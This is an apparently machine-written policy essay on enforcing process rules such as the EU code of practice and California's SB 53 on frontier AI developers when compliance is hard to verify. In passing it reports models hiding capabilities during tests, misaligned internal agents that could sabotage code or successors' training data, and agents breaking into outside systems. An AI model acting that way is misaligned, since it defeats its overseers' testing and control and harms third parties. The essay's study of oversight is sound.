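# Enforcing process standards for frontier AI developers across borders when compliance cannot be fully verified

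## What process standards are and why compliance with them is hard to verify

A process standard is a rule about how work must be done. It prescribes steps, checks, records and sign-offs, but not what the work will produce. Food plants, airlines, chemical works and audit firms have operated under such rules for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now do too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, both from 2025, consist mostly of duties to assess risks, test, document and report. To enforce these duties, a regulator, often in another country, has to find out what a company did internally, and the evidence is seldom complete.

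### Rules about plans, actions and results

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, quote the definition used by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, under which a standard provides "rules, guidelines, or characteristics for activities or their results". A process standard governs the activity, while a performance standard sets the required result and leaves the method to the firm, as when a law caps a factory's emissions without specifying how the factory must meet the cap.

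*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and matches a type of rule to each stage. Technology standards apply to acting and specify the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. Performance standards apply to output. Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires the firm to study its own hazards, choose controls, write procedures, check that staff follow them and keep records. Actual laws mix these types freely. The term "process standard" is broader than management-based regulation because it also covers technology standards that prescribe steps rather than equipment.

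The United States, for example, applies management-based standards to meat and poultry plants. Since 1996, the Department of Agriculture has required each plant to find the points in its production line where it can remove or limit contamination, set its own limit for each point, measure against that limit, and record what it did whenever a reading went over. The department also applies a performance standard, with its own sampling for E. coli and salmonella.

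Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of standard depends on how easily the government can measure the result and on how similar firms are, to one another and over time. If the result is easy to measure, a performance standard works, and firms will find the least costly way to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can work out one good method and require it. Management-based process rules are most useful when the government can do neither. Meat inspectors, for example, used to rely on sight and smell, which miss microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable food has left the plant. No one has devised a laboratory test for the safe handling of chemicals, and the accidents the rules are meant to prevent are rare.

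Regulators tend to choose process standards because they cannot yet measure the result, which also makes breaches harder to prove. A bad reading is enough to prove that a developer breached a performance standard. To enforce a process standard, the regulator must reconstruct what people did, with little evidence from the outcome to help.

The regulator could avoid this trouble if firms did the work for their own reasons, and Coglianese and Lazer modelled when they would. Planning costs a firm *C*, and carrying out the plan brings a payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(*M*). If E(*M*) − *C* and *M* are both positive, no mandate is necessary. If E(*M*) − *C* is negative but *M* is positive, requiring the firm to plan is enough. Massachusetts took this approach in its Toxics Use Reduction Act,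 which requires plants to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to follow those plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

If *M* is negative, the government must require firms to carry out their plans and check that they do. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that the most common case is that both quantities are negative. They also note that enforcement can undermine planning, because a firm that expects the government to enforce its plan has a reason to hide costly problems or avoid looking for them.

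### Why frontier AI gets process rules

The harms that worry lawmakers most, such as a model helping someone disable a power grid or escaping its operators' control, are severe and rare. Under a performance standard that prohibited these harms, regulators would learn nothing useful for years, and then would learn of a violation only after the harm had occurred. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that next year's model will be safe, because it will be a different model.

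Testing what a model can do is the obvious substitute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as "nascent". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, holds that capabilities are rising faster than the ability to measure them. It adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested and understate what it can do, and it counts behaviour that undermines control among the major practical obstacles to safety testing today.

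Technology standards are not much better suited to AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed design rules, and that management-based regulation fits it best. They think a performance test still makes sense for a narrow product such as an AI-assisted car brake, but expect much more difficulty with models that people can use for almost anything. Their argument covers AI as a whole, and the point about variety is weaker for frontier developers, who are few and build broadly similar systems by broadly similar methods. The speed of change still rules out fixed design rules for them. But because there are so few of them, compared with the more than 25,000 sites covered by the American rule on chemical process safety, an enforcer could watch each one far more closely than any food agency watches a fish plant.

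Timing also matters, because a rule that applies only from the point of sale misses risks that arise earlier. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that rules must cover development because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. The case has grown stronger since developers began to rely on their own newest models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how models used internally often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and are sometimes "helpful-only", meaning that they comply with any request. Such a model may have access to the company's private code and be able to launch training runs. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe the risk that if the model were misaligned (pursuing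 aims its developer did not intend) or an attacker had tampered with it, it could plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data of its successors.

### An example: the cyber-test rule

Suppose a government requires AI developers to test each new model for dangerous cyber capability before their staff use it as an agent. The developer must record the result and hold back use until the person responsible has signed off on named safeguards. An agent here is a model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Dangerous cyber capability is, roughly, the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. The safeguards might be an isolated network, live monitoring of the agent's actions, and a short list of passwords the agent may hold.

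Both alternatives have defects. A performance standard ("no internal agent may break into an outside system") lets the regulator bring a case only after someone has noticed a break-in and traced it. A technology standard ("all agents must run on machines without an internet connection") is easy to inspect, but it would block much ordinary work, and a change in how developers run agents could make it pointless within months. The cyber-test rule leaves the choice of test to the developer, who knows the model best.

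A testing requirement probably belongs in the part of Coglianese and Lazer's model where both quantities are negative. Testing takes staff and computing time, and a positive result delays the developer by weeks while competitors carry on. The developer has some interest in keeping a model that might break into systems off its own network, but that only reduces the conflict, so somebody still has to check compliance.

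### Three causes of incomplete verification

Some acts leave no reliable trace. American fish processors follow the same kind of rules as the meat plants, and in the first years of those rules the Food and Drug Administration could visit each processor only about once a year. An inspector looked at a single product line, and in about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspection consisted of reviewing paperwork. The agency had only the firm's own records for all other days, and a firm that fears a penalty has reason to make its records look good. Under the cyber-test rule, a file with a date and a score can show that a test took place, but it is weak evidence of how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out. The word "before" is also hard to apply. Kwon and Casper observe that a company can go from experimenting with an internal model to relying on it daily without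 any moment that clearly counts as deployment, and that one tested model can split into several variants that nobody has tested. An engineer who connects such a variant to the company's code for an afternoon leaves at most a line in a log that the company controls.

Other evidence exists but stays secret. Massachusetts treats firms' toxics plans as their property and does not publish them. Charnock and colleagues list what frontier developers could disclose about internal models, including how long the models run without human steering, who has access and how the developer has attacked its own safeguards. They also list reasons to withhold this information: competitors could learn about workflows and how the developer allocates computing power, and a description of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. For the cyber-test rule, the record is hazardous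 because a full account of what the model broke into and how would partly serve as instructions for doing the same. If a security agency had lent the developer its test targets, state secrecy would also apply.

How much developers need to keep secret depends on who is asking, though. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. But Kwon and Casper note that under SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, even the regulator receives summaries of internal-use risks without the underlying test data. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) already reports friction over what those evaluators may publish. The problem is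 even harder between rival governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets the goal of checking large-scale AI work against agreed rules without leaks, meaning any unauthorised access, public or not. It examines more than 20 mechanisms for doing this and lists research problems that remain unsolved.

The last reason compliance is hard to verify is that experts can read the same file and disagree about whether the work was good enough, so even full disclosure does not solve the problem. Coglianese and Lazer remark that neither a firm nor an inspector may know what an "appropriate" procedure for reducing toxic chemicals is. American meat inspectors were on site in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, because most lacked the training in microbiology to judge whether the plan was sound. Similarly, if a developer handed over every prompt,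 log and score from its cyber test, one expert might say that the model failed because the testers gave it poor tools and two hours, while another might say that everybody tests this way. They could both be right, because there is no settled method to compare the test with. The formal standards bodies are unlikely to produce one soon. After 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that these bodies should keep to well-established issues and leave the technical frontier to newer and faster institutions. They studied fairness in language models, but their point about speed applies at least as much to cyber capability.

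*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence lacks the right structure to support the claim. On this view, no amount of outside testing can establish that a model has no hidden objectives or that its worst capabilities stay within some bound. For example, a clean cyber test shows that particular testers with particular tools did not get the model to break into a system, but it does not show that the model is unable to.

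This argument does less damage to process standards than it first seems, because it applies to laws that require proof of a property. The cyber-test rule instead requires a test, a record and a delay, and a regulator may be able to prove all three for a model that nobody can prove is safe. But if any test satisfies the rule, a developer can comply with an hour's work and learn nothing. If the rule requires an adequate test, the dispute among experts arises again.

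The right remedy depends on why compliance is hard to verify. Better logging helps when a process leaves no trace, but it doesn't address secrecy. Even a regulator with security clearance and full access still faces disagreement over quality.

### Monitoring, verifying and enforcing

People use "monitoring", "verifying" and "enforcing" loosely, but the differences matter when the evidence is partial. Monitoring means routinely collecting information about conduct, whether or not anyone suspects a breach, for example through a quarterly report on internal models. Verifying means establishing, from evidence beyond the developer's own word, whether the developer followed the rule in a given instance, such as whether staff used a particular model as an agent in March and whether the test came first. Enforcing means attaching a consequence to that finding, such as an order, a fine or a ban from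 the market.

A regulator can have one of these without the others. The meat inspectors monitored continuously but could not verify the design of the plans. The Food and Drug Administration could verify a good deal about fish processors, but its data suggested that three years into the programme most still had plans that broke the rule. Enforcement also does not require perfect verification. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the firm responds to the expected penalty, which the government can raise by making detection more likely or the consequences harsher.

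### Who can inspect and who wants to regulate

Most frontier developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the rest are Chinese, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and a few are based elsewhere, the best known being Mistral AI in France. The host country, where a developer's staff, records and computers are, can send officials to inspect the premises, and its courts can order the developer to hand over its logs. Other countries can request information in writing and control access to their own markets.

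The European Union has gone furthest with this second kind of power. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) explained in May that from 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models with access down to the source code, and seek a model's withdrawal from the European market. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover back these powers. He also thought the office had far too few staff for the job. Of the five signatories of the EU code that he names, only Mistral is European.

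The host has mixed motives for regulating. It collects the taxes and gains the strategic advantage, while an agent that breaks out of a company's network can do damage anywhere. Hosts do sometimes regulate, as California did with SB 53. Foreign regulators have the least leverage over the kind of conduct that the cyber-test rule covers, because their leverage over a developer comes from the sale of a product, and the rule applies before there is one. Kwon and Casper found this gap in the EU's arrangements. A developer must submit the detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, European officials receive mainly a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures.

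## Writing requirements whose breach can be shown

An enforcer proves a breach by showing that a record conflicts with a sentence in the rule. The drafter determines how easy that will be, mostly by choosing whom the rule covers, which step it requires and by when, who makes the decision, what record must exist, what counts as a deviation and who may change the text. The European Union and California have made these choices very differently. In Europe, independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a common set of rules that developers can sign. California makes each large developer write its own rules and then holds it to them.

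### Whom the rule covers

SB 53 uses training compute and revenue to identify the developers it regulates. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a safety framework.

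Applying this test does not require judging whether a model is dangerous. Revenue can be checked against accounts and tax returns. Computing power is harder to check, because the developer holds the logs and can dispute what belongs in the total. The test also leaves a gap, because a laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model in the world and owe no framework until its revenue reached the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover.

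The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. It stays easy to prove that a model has passed a fixed threshold, but the threshold gradually stops distinguishing frontier models from others.

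Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance are not on the list.

### One commitment, from general duty to update

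Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that come with frontier capabilities. That obligation would be hard to enforce on its own. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a series of required actions, many of them with dates. The chapter's treatment of one risk, cyber offence, shows how.

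Every signatory must examine cyber offence, one of four risks the chapter names. (The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.) In its framework, the developer must divide cyber capability into measurable tiers, with at least one above any the model has reached. The developer also outlines the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

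Before release, the developer runs a full assessment. Its testers must draw out at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in its risk scenarios could. They need relevant qualifications, such as three years' work in the field, and enough computing power and time. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for evaluators and found none. The developer then judges the risk against its own criteria, with a safety margin, and may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable.

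By the time the model reaches the market, the AI Office should have a Model Report explaining why the developer considers the risk acceptable, under what conditions that argument would fail and how the developer made the decision. The report also contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the office can ask for more. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Random selection is valuable because a developer that picked its own samples could send only the runs in which the model did badly. Someone reading a few random transcripts may notice that the testers gave the model a broken tool.

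The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the report's argument no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools or a near miss. If it has changed the model deliberately and plans to release the changed version, it must finish updating the report before the release. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must also write a new report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, and the review must cover every departure from the framework and the reasons for it. An enforcer who later finds a departure missing from the review can cite both the departure and the omission as failures.

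Much of this chain is easy to check, such as whether a report is late or whether a test comes with five samples or four. But the gap that Kwon and Casper found in reporting on in-house models also affects testing. The duty to find the risk acceptable extends to development and use, but until a developer prepares to release the model, the chapter mainly requires lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses. The developer could run a new model as an internal agent for months based on automated checks it designed itself.

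### Letting the developer write the rule

SB 53 contains no such chain. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. The law does not specify what the approach should be. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required outside audits of compliance from 2030, which left the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires only that the developer describe how it uses third parties.

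A developer can face civil penalties under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has. The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. On its face, though, that exception covers only statements, so a developer that departs from its framework through an honest mistake has still broken the law.

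There is a good case for having developers write the rules, because they can name a particular test, committee or deadline where a legislature would have to be vague. A company can also hardly complain that it did not understand its own document. But every exact promise could lead to a lawsuit, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to take it out. Coglianese and Lazer worry about firms that avoid looking for costly problems, and firms may avoid precise wording for a similar reason.

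A regulator's text binds all developers alike, and no single company can weaken it. Its drafters know less about each developer's methods, however, and tend to use vague terms. Samwald and colleagues use "appropriate" throughout and define it as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose. They define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. To prove that a test fell short of the state of the art, an enforcer would need experts to establish where the forefront was in the month of the test. Broad wording does keep up with the technology, and Samwald and colleagues instruct readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which makes it harder to escape on a technicality. Exact numbers would be easier to enforce, but they provoke more resistance. Lobbyists complained that a draft's expectations about evaluators' time,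 computing budgets and access went far beyond current norms.

The code's security provisions contain the most promising compromise in either text. They list specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication and a register of every device that stores the model's parameters. A developer may use an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the alternative in its Model Report. Similarly, a developer that relies on a particular method elsewhere in the chapter must keep track of why it chose that method. An enforcer can show that such a justification is missing even where experts disagree about the quality of the method.

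The two regimes differ less sharply in practice, because the documents borrow from one another. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the code's third draft with passages from companies' published documents. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, is a model framework for an imaginary developer that draws on both the code and SB 53.

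### A clause that its author could interpret

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cyber capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, this level requires additional safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

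The dispute concerned a different set of safeguards, meant to prevent the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework also required these safeguards for a model at this level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied. The company thought the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.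 GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and the company's internal experts agreed.

The critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that its model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

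That admission fits poorly with the company's treatment of cyber risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the High level, but treats it as High because it cannot rule this out. Although the company was also uncertain about autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards there were unnecessary. There may be good reasons for the difference, and proxy tests are some evidence. But a better clause would have specified in advance what happens when the developer cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold. The card also presents the model as suited to long-running tasks, which sounds like autonomy to a lay reader but may well fall short of what the framework means by the term.

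The timing of OpenAI's clarification raises another drafting problem. The company published it on the day of release, in a different document from the framework. SB 53 required nothing further if OpenAI was only explaining what the clause had always meant, but if it was materially changing the clause, it had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification. The law provides no test for telling an explanation from a change. California's Attorney General, who alone can bring a case, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that developers adopt a plan of their choice, amend it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it.

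### A rule that its author could rewrite

A precisely worded commitment offers no protection if the developer that wrote it can replace it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy set out the safeguards each capability level would require and included a commitment to pause. An outsider with enough access could have tested such a promise by checking whether the model had reached the level, whether the safeguard existed and whether training had continued regardless.

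Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, with provision for external review. An appendix deals with competitors.

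When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had learned a great deal in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The competitive argument is also understandable, since a developer that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so anyone who read the pause as an unconditional promise had overlooked that warning.

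Outsiders may well learn more under the new policy, but a breach is harder to prove because whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends on its competitors' unreleased models, which neither Anthropic nor a regulator can see.

Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, so the episode did not test SB 53. But the law would allow the same change to a binding framework if the developer published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Until then, outsiders could be comparing the developer's conduct with a text that no longer applied. Unlike SB 53, the EU code requires each update to keep the framework at least state of the art. It also requires a dated changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so an enforcer investigating conduct that spring would first have to establish which version applied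 on which day.

### Whether process rules change results

This drafting is worthwhile only if the required steps change outcomes. The most relevant evidence comes from pollution-planning laws like the one in Massachusetts, which 14 American states had adopted. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) uses the federal inventory of toxic releases to compare changes at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Releases fell by roughly 30% at plants under a planning law relative to the others, and Bennear could detect the effect for about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants under these laws were also more likely to report that they had reduced pollution at its source.

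That is a large effect for laws that mostly require a plan. But the plants report their own releases, and they don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set quantity of it. Part of the decline may therefore be plants dropping out of the data. States that pass such laws may also differ from other states in ways that comparing trends cannot correct for.

The evidence on voluntary certification is more mixed. ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, requires a firm to document its procedures and follow them. Outside certifiers check that it does, but the standard sets no level of quality for the product. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived grew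 faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Because the adopters chose to seek certification, good management may explain both the certificate and the growth. The effect on injuries may have been small because ISO 9001 is not designed to improve workplace safety.

Neither result transfers easily to frontier AI. Many plants had their own reasons to carry out their plans, while a developer has fewer reasons of its own to test for dangerous capabilities. Bennear could also use an outcome that plants reported every year. Nobody can run her comparison on catastrophes that have not happened, so evidence on AI process rules will have to come from intermediate results, such as whether developers that follow the rules find more problems before release.

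### The cyber-test rule, rewritten

A first draft of the cyber-test rule might read: "Developers shall carry out appropriate testing for dangerous cyber capability before significant internal use, and shall apply adequate safeguards." A developer could defend almost any conduct under that sentence. The version below addresses the drafting choices one at a time, using elements of both regimes.

1. The rule covers any developer that meets SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue.
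2. Before anyone gives a model access to a command line, a browser or company code outside an isolated test network, the developer completes the cyber tests on its current filed list. A version with further training or new tools counts as a new model.
3. The tests last at least 20 business days, use the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and give the model tools at least as good as those that staff will give it.
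4. A named officer who does not run research or products signs the results and a list of safeguards. If the results leave doubt about whether the model has the capability, the officer treats it as having it.
5. The developer keeps the prompts, logs, scores and access records for five years.
6. Access before the signature is a breach, and so is a missing record. A developer that departs from any other step gives the regulator its reasons in writing within five business days.
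7. The developer may change its list of tests by filing a new one with reasons. The change takes effect after 30 days and does not apply to a model already under test.

An outsider with the records could now decide the central question by comparing the time of the signature with the time the model first had access to a tool. The fourth clause settles the point OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed on. The last clause prevents a developer from rewriting the test after seeing the score.

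A delay of twenty business days, or four weeks, would mean that a developer producing a new variant every week could never use its latest one. Such a developer would ask for an exemption, and the EU code shows what one might look like. It lets a developer skip much of the work for a model that scores no higher on light benchmarks than one already assessed, as long as no known difference between the two could materially raise the risk. The scores are easy to check, but deciding whether a known difference could materially raise the risk requires the kind of judgement that the rewrite was meant to remove.

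Naming the tests in the rule itself would have been even more precise, but it would have been a mistake. OpenAI says it introduced a simulated-network test in April 2025, rebuilt its set of hacking challenges in July, and added new scenarios in August and November and in February 2026. A law that listed the tests of April 2025 would have been out of date by that summer. The rewritten rule therefore lets the developer choose the tests, so a developer can again choose weak ones.

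Bright lines also catch people who have done no harm. An engineer who connects a weak variant to the company's code for ten minutes breaks this rule as clearly as a company that runs an untested model for a month. And a developer trying to evade the rule would build a tool that doesn't count as "a command line, a browser or company code".

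## Gathering evidence about practices inside a developer

Under the rewritten cyber-test rule, a case depends on when the officer signed and when the model first had access to a tool. The developer's own systems record both times. A regulator can look for them in published documents, demand them from the developer, test the model, wait for an incident report, hear from an employee or measure computing use. Each method can reveal different facts, and a developer can obstruct each in a different way.

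### Published documents

Developers publish safety frameworks and, with most major models, a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. These documents are good evidence of what a developer promised and when, but they don't show that staff did what they describe. Sometimes they are still enough to support an allegation, as when the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the company's account of GPT-5.3-Codex.

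Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked within that limit in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onwards. The commitments covered matters such as outside testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On weight security, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

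A zero means the researchers found no relevant public information. The company may have had excellent security without disclosing it, as many security officers would advise. Another company could earn points with a well-written page about a practice its staff often skip. To score conduct, an outsider needs a second source to check the page against, and for most internal practices only the developer has one. Less than a year after the study appeared, agents run by the top-scoring company broke into another company's systems. The score did not indicate this risk, though one incident doesn't discredit a rubric that covered much besides containment.

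Developers can also tailor what they publish to the scoring rubric. If they know that a scorer looks for a statement about outside testing, they can publish one that mentions no dates, hours or model versions. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. The most useful statements for an enforcer are specific enough that they could turn out to be false, because SB 53 penalises materially false statements about compliance.

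### Information requests

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access to much more than developers publish. Under *Article 91*, it can request the documents the Act requires a developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

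In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. The dialogues had been running for a year when the formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in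 charge, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The first set of questions, as Mondaq describes it, covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluation, and monitoring of models after they reach the market. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The second set concerned training data and copyright. Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. They had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with EU copyright law. Boursorama and Borak apply the figure of 30 to both subjects together, so it is unclear how many developers received the safety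 questions.

The Commission at first declined to name any recipient. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported Virkkunen's explanation that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that she had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

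Developers have to answer the August letters, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 says that the provider of a model "shall supply the information requested", and it does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request about a model at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. By contrast, Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system (a product built on a model) when the system falls under the AI Office's exclusive competence.

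The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, after both companies disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen herself gave the timing in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the contact to October, but relies on unnamed sources. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to a news report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. In December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected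 formal proceedings within weeks.

In November, the Commission was still asking for a basic count. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A regulator can use a request to obtain an existing document and make someone answerable for its accuracy. But if the developer never made the record or never noticed the event, the regulator cannot learn what happened even from an honest answer.

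A dishonest developer can obstruct a regulator without lying. It can answer only the literal question, send 10,000 pages where ten would do, or stop writing down the things it expects the regulator to ask for. The best defence is to ask for specific records instead of descriptions. A developer asked to describe its testing process can send a description drafted by its lawyers. That is much harder to do when the request is for the access log of one named model for the first week of March, because the developer has to produce the log, explain why it has none, or forge it.

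Critics of the EU's arrangements think requests are a weak way to gather evidence. Uuk reports an open letter to EU leaders in which three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing use and test results. They are right about the reliance on self-declarations, since a developer runs its own tests, judges its own results and writes the report that the AI Office reads. The threat of a fine for misleading answers makes this better than an unsupported promise, but the threat works only if someone can detect those answers.

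Catching violations requires staff. *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express) reports that the AI Office added 38 people for enforcement (see also Fortune, 2026). That is roughly one new official for each company that received a request in August, and some of those companies employ thousands. Christoph complained in May that the office was badly understaffed, and it probably still is, although a few specialists can do a lot if they concentrate on a handful of developers and ask narrow questions.

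### Testing the model directly

An official who doubts a developer's test results can run new tests. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Office may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

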